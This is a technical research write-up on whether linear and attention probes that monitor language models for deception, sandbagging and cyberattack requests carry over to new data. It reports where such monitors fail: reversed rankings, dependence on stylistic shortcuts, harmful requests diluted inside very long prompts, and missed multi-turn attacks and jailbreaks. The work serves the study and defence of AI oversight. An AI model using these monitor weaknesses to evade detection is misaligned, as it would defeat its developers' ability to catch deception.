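Apollo Research released the data for its Llama 3.3 70B probe, and a 2026 experiment used it to repeat the tests on five Llama and Gemma models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. Each model processed responses written by the 70B model. Each probe was placed at 27.5% depth, the relative position of Apollo's layer 22, and trained on one of three datasets (role-playing, insider trading or sandbagging). The mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out responses from the same dataset. Across 30 tests on a different dataset, the mean was 0.468.

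The probes trained on role-playing ranked the sandbagging responses backwards in all five models, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273. Because this happened in models from two families, the cause is probably in the data. The role-playing responses are free dialogue, while the sandbagging responses answer multiple-choice questions. In the sandbagging data, the benchmark that a question comes from also predicts the label with an AUROC of 0.946, so a probe could do very well within that dataset without detecting sandbagging.

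The choice of tokens also affected the result. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe that averaged over the whole response scored 0.221 on sandbagging, while one that averaged over only the last four tokens scored 0.577.

Yoo and Skapars tested the same transfer in one of these models, Llama 3.1 8B. Their probe at layer 15 had an AUROC of 0.606 on sandbagging, compared with 0.157 in the five-model experiment, which used roughly the ninth layer. The probes also differed in how they scaled the activations and fitted the weights, so depth may explain only part of the difference. If depth does explain it, moving to a better layer changed a reversed ranking into a weak but correct one. Averaging the two layers would lose that correct ranking, because the reversed signal is much stronger.

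Yoo and Skapars improved detection much more by choosing better directions within layer 15. They reduced the activations to the top 100 principal components of the role-playing data, then used labelled examples from the new dataset to select a small set of those components, 14 on average for sandbagging. The probe's weights still came from the role-playing data alone. On held-out examples, the AUROC rose from 0.606 to 0.832 for sandbagging and from 0.706 to 0.929 for insider-trading reports.

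They also tried to find good components without labels from the new data. For each component, a language model described how the role-playing responses with the highest values differed from those with the lowest, and rated how well that difference would carry over to other settings. A probe on the 19 top-rated components scored 0.881 on insider-trading reports but only 0.662 on sandbagging. The components that the original probe relied on most transferred no better than the full activations, so good performance on the training data was a poor guide to which directions would transfer.

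### From short prompts to a million tokens

A probe can also fail because the way it combines tokens does not suit the new data. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on the middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training set had about 3,200 examples, nearly all short single prompts. Some of the test prompts were close to a million tokens long and combined a short harmful request with whole code repositories.

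Averaging over tokens dilutes such a request, and attention over tokens can too. Suppose the request takes up 100 tokens, each with an attention score 5 higher than that of an ordinary token. Each of these tokens then has e⁵ ≈ 148 times the weight of an ordinary one. The request gets 94% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 1.6% in a prompt of 900,000 tokens.

Kramár and colleagues therefore designed probes that depend less on length. The first, MultiMax, takes the highest-scoring token for each of several learned vectors v₁, v₂ and so on, and adds up the results:

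s = Σₖ maxⱼ (vₖ·yⱼ)

where yⱼ is the activation of token j after a small neural network has transformed it. The other design takes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest window, so that one odd token has less influence.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Attacks over several turns missed | Automated jailbreaks missed |
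|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, switched to MultiMax after training | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Attention within windows, then maximum | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text monitor | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

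The window-based probe nearly matched the probe trained on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much to train. But it handled other shifts less well, missing about a quarter of the attacks that built up over several turns and over 40% of the requests that another Gemini model had hidden in a story. The training set had only 41 of the multi-turn attacks. Kramár and colleagues conclude that probes need both a suitable architecture and varied training data to generalise widely.

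They did not test probes on all layers, which they list as a limitation. More layers would probably not help the mean probe on long prompts. If 100 of 900,000 tokens belong to the harmful request, they make up the same tiny share of the average at every layer.

Combining the window-based probe with a text monitor gave a lower error than using either alone, although the error bars are wide. The text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged only the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain.

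### A contest in lie detection

In July 2026, Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric ran a lie-detection contest called Aletheia's Quest. Nineteen teams tried to detect lies by models with 27 to 120 billion parameters, including versions fine-tuned to lie in particular styles. In the black-box track, detectors could use the text, question the suspect model and consult a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model as a judge. In the white-box track, they could also use the suspect model's activations and output probabilities.

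EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, led both tracks for most of the month. It trained more than ten linear probes, which often did well on the development data but fell to chance or below on the contest's datasets. After the contest, it ran five of them on a wider collection of deception datasets. Each did very well on some datasets but gave significantly reversed rankings on at least one new dataset, much like the below-chance probes on Liars' Bench.

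EleutherAI therefore relied mainly on the text judge, which processed each transcript in four steps:

1. Answer the user's question without seeing the suspect model's reply.
2. Rewrite the reply as a list of plain factual statements.
3. Decide whether the reply is honest or deceptive.
4. Decide again with the two options in the opposite order, to cancel any preference for one position.

For the white-box track, the team added a self-evaluation signal. They showed the suspect model its own transcript, presented as someone else's, and asked whether the last reply was accurate and honest. They gave the relative probability of "no" and "yes" the same weight as the judge's score.

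The entry used a single linear probe, which it applied only when the transcript involved tools and the judge found no factual claims to check. The probe's direction is the difference in mean activation between cases where a model followed an instruction to lie and cases where it stayed honest despite the same instruction. This is a sensible choice of training data because the instruction is present in both sets, so the probe can't succeed by detecting it.

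Averaged over the three model families, these are the AUROCs on the contest's two validation sets:

| Detector | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' best baseline probe | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Organisers' text judge | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| EleutherAI, black-box | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| EleutherAI, white-box | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Most of EleutherAI's improvement on Notus came from using the judge better. Access to the model's internals added only about 0.02, and the scores don't separate the probe's contribution from the self-evaluation's. On the last day, the SAIN team overtook EleutherAI in both tracks using a fine-tuned model and extensive prompting.

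The judge's success may not carry over to other lies, because many of the contest's lies were false statements about the world. EleutherAI illustrated this with 120 trivia questions, half of which Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly in all five attempts and half incorrectly in all five. The team attached the same reply to every question, saying that the model didn't know the answer. Although the replies were identical, three judges separated the false denials from the true ones with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Whether the Qwen judge could answer the question itself predicted the label even better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. A judge can use its own knowledge to guess what the suspect model knows, but this would not help it detect a hidden goal.

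### A single-layer probe that transferred

McKenzie and colleagues had more success with new data, using one layer of Llama 3.3 70B and synthetic training examples. When they simply asked GPT-4o for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, the results depended too heavily on certain words. They therefore asked it for a range of situations, then for messages about each one in different tones, lengths, languages and styles. They removed ambiguous messages and those that a word-counting classifier could label from words such as "minor" or "trivial".

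The resulting probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on six datasets from other sources, five of which contain natural text, such as medical records and posts about mental health. Adding 32 labelled examples from the new setting improved the probes, and with more examples they outperformed the best language-model monitor.

High stakes are probably easier to detect than deception. A medical emergency is usually clear from the text, whereas a lie may look the same as an honest answer. GPT-4o also labelled both the training and the test data, and the researchers left ambiguous cases out of the test. Although the best probe ranked cases well, it still missed most high-stakes cases at a strict threshold.

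Some shortcuts also remained after the filtering. The probe flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted the word "emergency".

### Which errors more layers can remove

Combining layers can remove errors that differ between layers, such as independent noise or the loss of a signal in one layer, but not an error that every layer's probe has learned from the same training data. A model with three layers can illustrate both cases.

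Let x be 1 for a lie and −1 for an honest answer. Let y be 1 for formal language and −1 for casual language. In the training data, all the lies happen to be formal and all the honest answers casual, so y = x. Suppose the probes on the three layers end up with the scores

z₁ = 0.1x + 0.9y + e₁

z₂ = 0.3x + 0.7y + e₂

z₃ = 0.5x + 0.5y + e₃

where e₁, e₂ and e₃ are independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. On data like the training set, every score equals x plus noise, so all three probes look equally good. These are the AUROCs there and in two kinds of new data:

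| Data | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Layer 1 loses the signal, the others keep it | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Lies are casual and honest answers formal | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.16 |

In the second row, averaging protects an operator who might otherwise have picked layer 1. In the last row, y = −x, so the average score is −0.4x plus noise, and averaging performs worse than two of the three layers do alone.

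Stacking does not help here. A second classifier trained on the same kind of data would find the three scores equally useful and give them equal weights. Better weights do exist, because

9z₃ − 5z₁ = 4x + 9e₃ − 5e₁

no longer depends on style. This score has an AUROC of 0.71 whether lies are formal or casual. But on the training data, 0.71 looks much worse than the average's 0.99, so no ordinary fitting procedure would choose it. A developer needs labelled examples in which lying and formal language don't go together. With such examples, even one layer may be enough, since its thousands of dimensions give a probe many ways to cancel the shortcut.

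The example assumes that a probe can detect the shortcut at every layer, which is plausible for style or topic because information tends to persist in the residual stream. But if the shortcut is faint at some layer, a probe there may learn more of the true signal and transfer better to new data.

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, found signs of both kinds of error. They trained over 2,000 probes to predict how reliable a model's answers are. The score below is 1 for a perfect ranking of the answers and 0 for a random one. The results are for short answers by Llama 3.1 8B:

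| Training data | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Several other datasets, including the same task | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 |

The middle layer leads by only 0.09 on familiar data, but by 0.49 when the training data come from several datasets on a different task. An ensemble could protect against a bad choice of layer, but only if it includes layers that still work on new data. A developer who picks layers by cross-validation on familiar data, as in LayerMix, may not be able to identify them from the scores.

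Even the probe on the middle layer lost about half its score when the task changed. Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes could still do well when trained and tested on each dataset separately. The activations still held the information, but its relationship to the label had changed. The probability the model assigned to its own answer requires no training and scored 0.57 on the same tests. A method that relied more on this probability as the activations moved further from the training data kept the combined score at 0.57 or higher, but it failed for long answers.

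More varied training data can help with shared errors by weakening the link between the label and any one shortcut. This fits Natarajan and colleagues' finding that the training instructions matter far more than the layer. But adding datasets does not guarantee good results on new data. *Latent Undertow* (2026) describes probes trained on 28 datasets at a time and tested on a 29th. The best design had a mean AUROC of 0.918 on the held-out dataset, compared with 0.998 on familiar data, and performance depended more on which dataset was held out than on the probe's design. In the FIBS study, doubling the number of sources made little difference.

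The new examples have to break the particular link that the probe relies on. Labels from the new task can do this directly, which may be why the stacked detectors of Beaglehole and colleagues appeared to transfer so well. Prompts or models optimised against a probe can also exploit weaknesses that ordinary new data would rarely expose.

Before deployment, a developer can check whether probes at different layers make the same errors by leaving one dataset at a time out of training and scoring it with a probe from every layer. If some layers consistently rank the examples in the left-out datasets correctly, choosing or averaging those layers should help. If every layer ranks a dataset's examples backwards, the probes need different training data.
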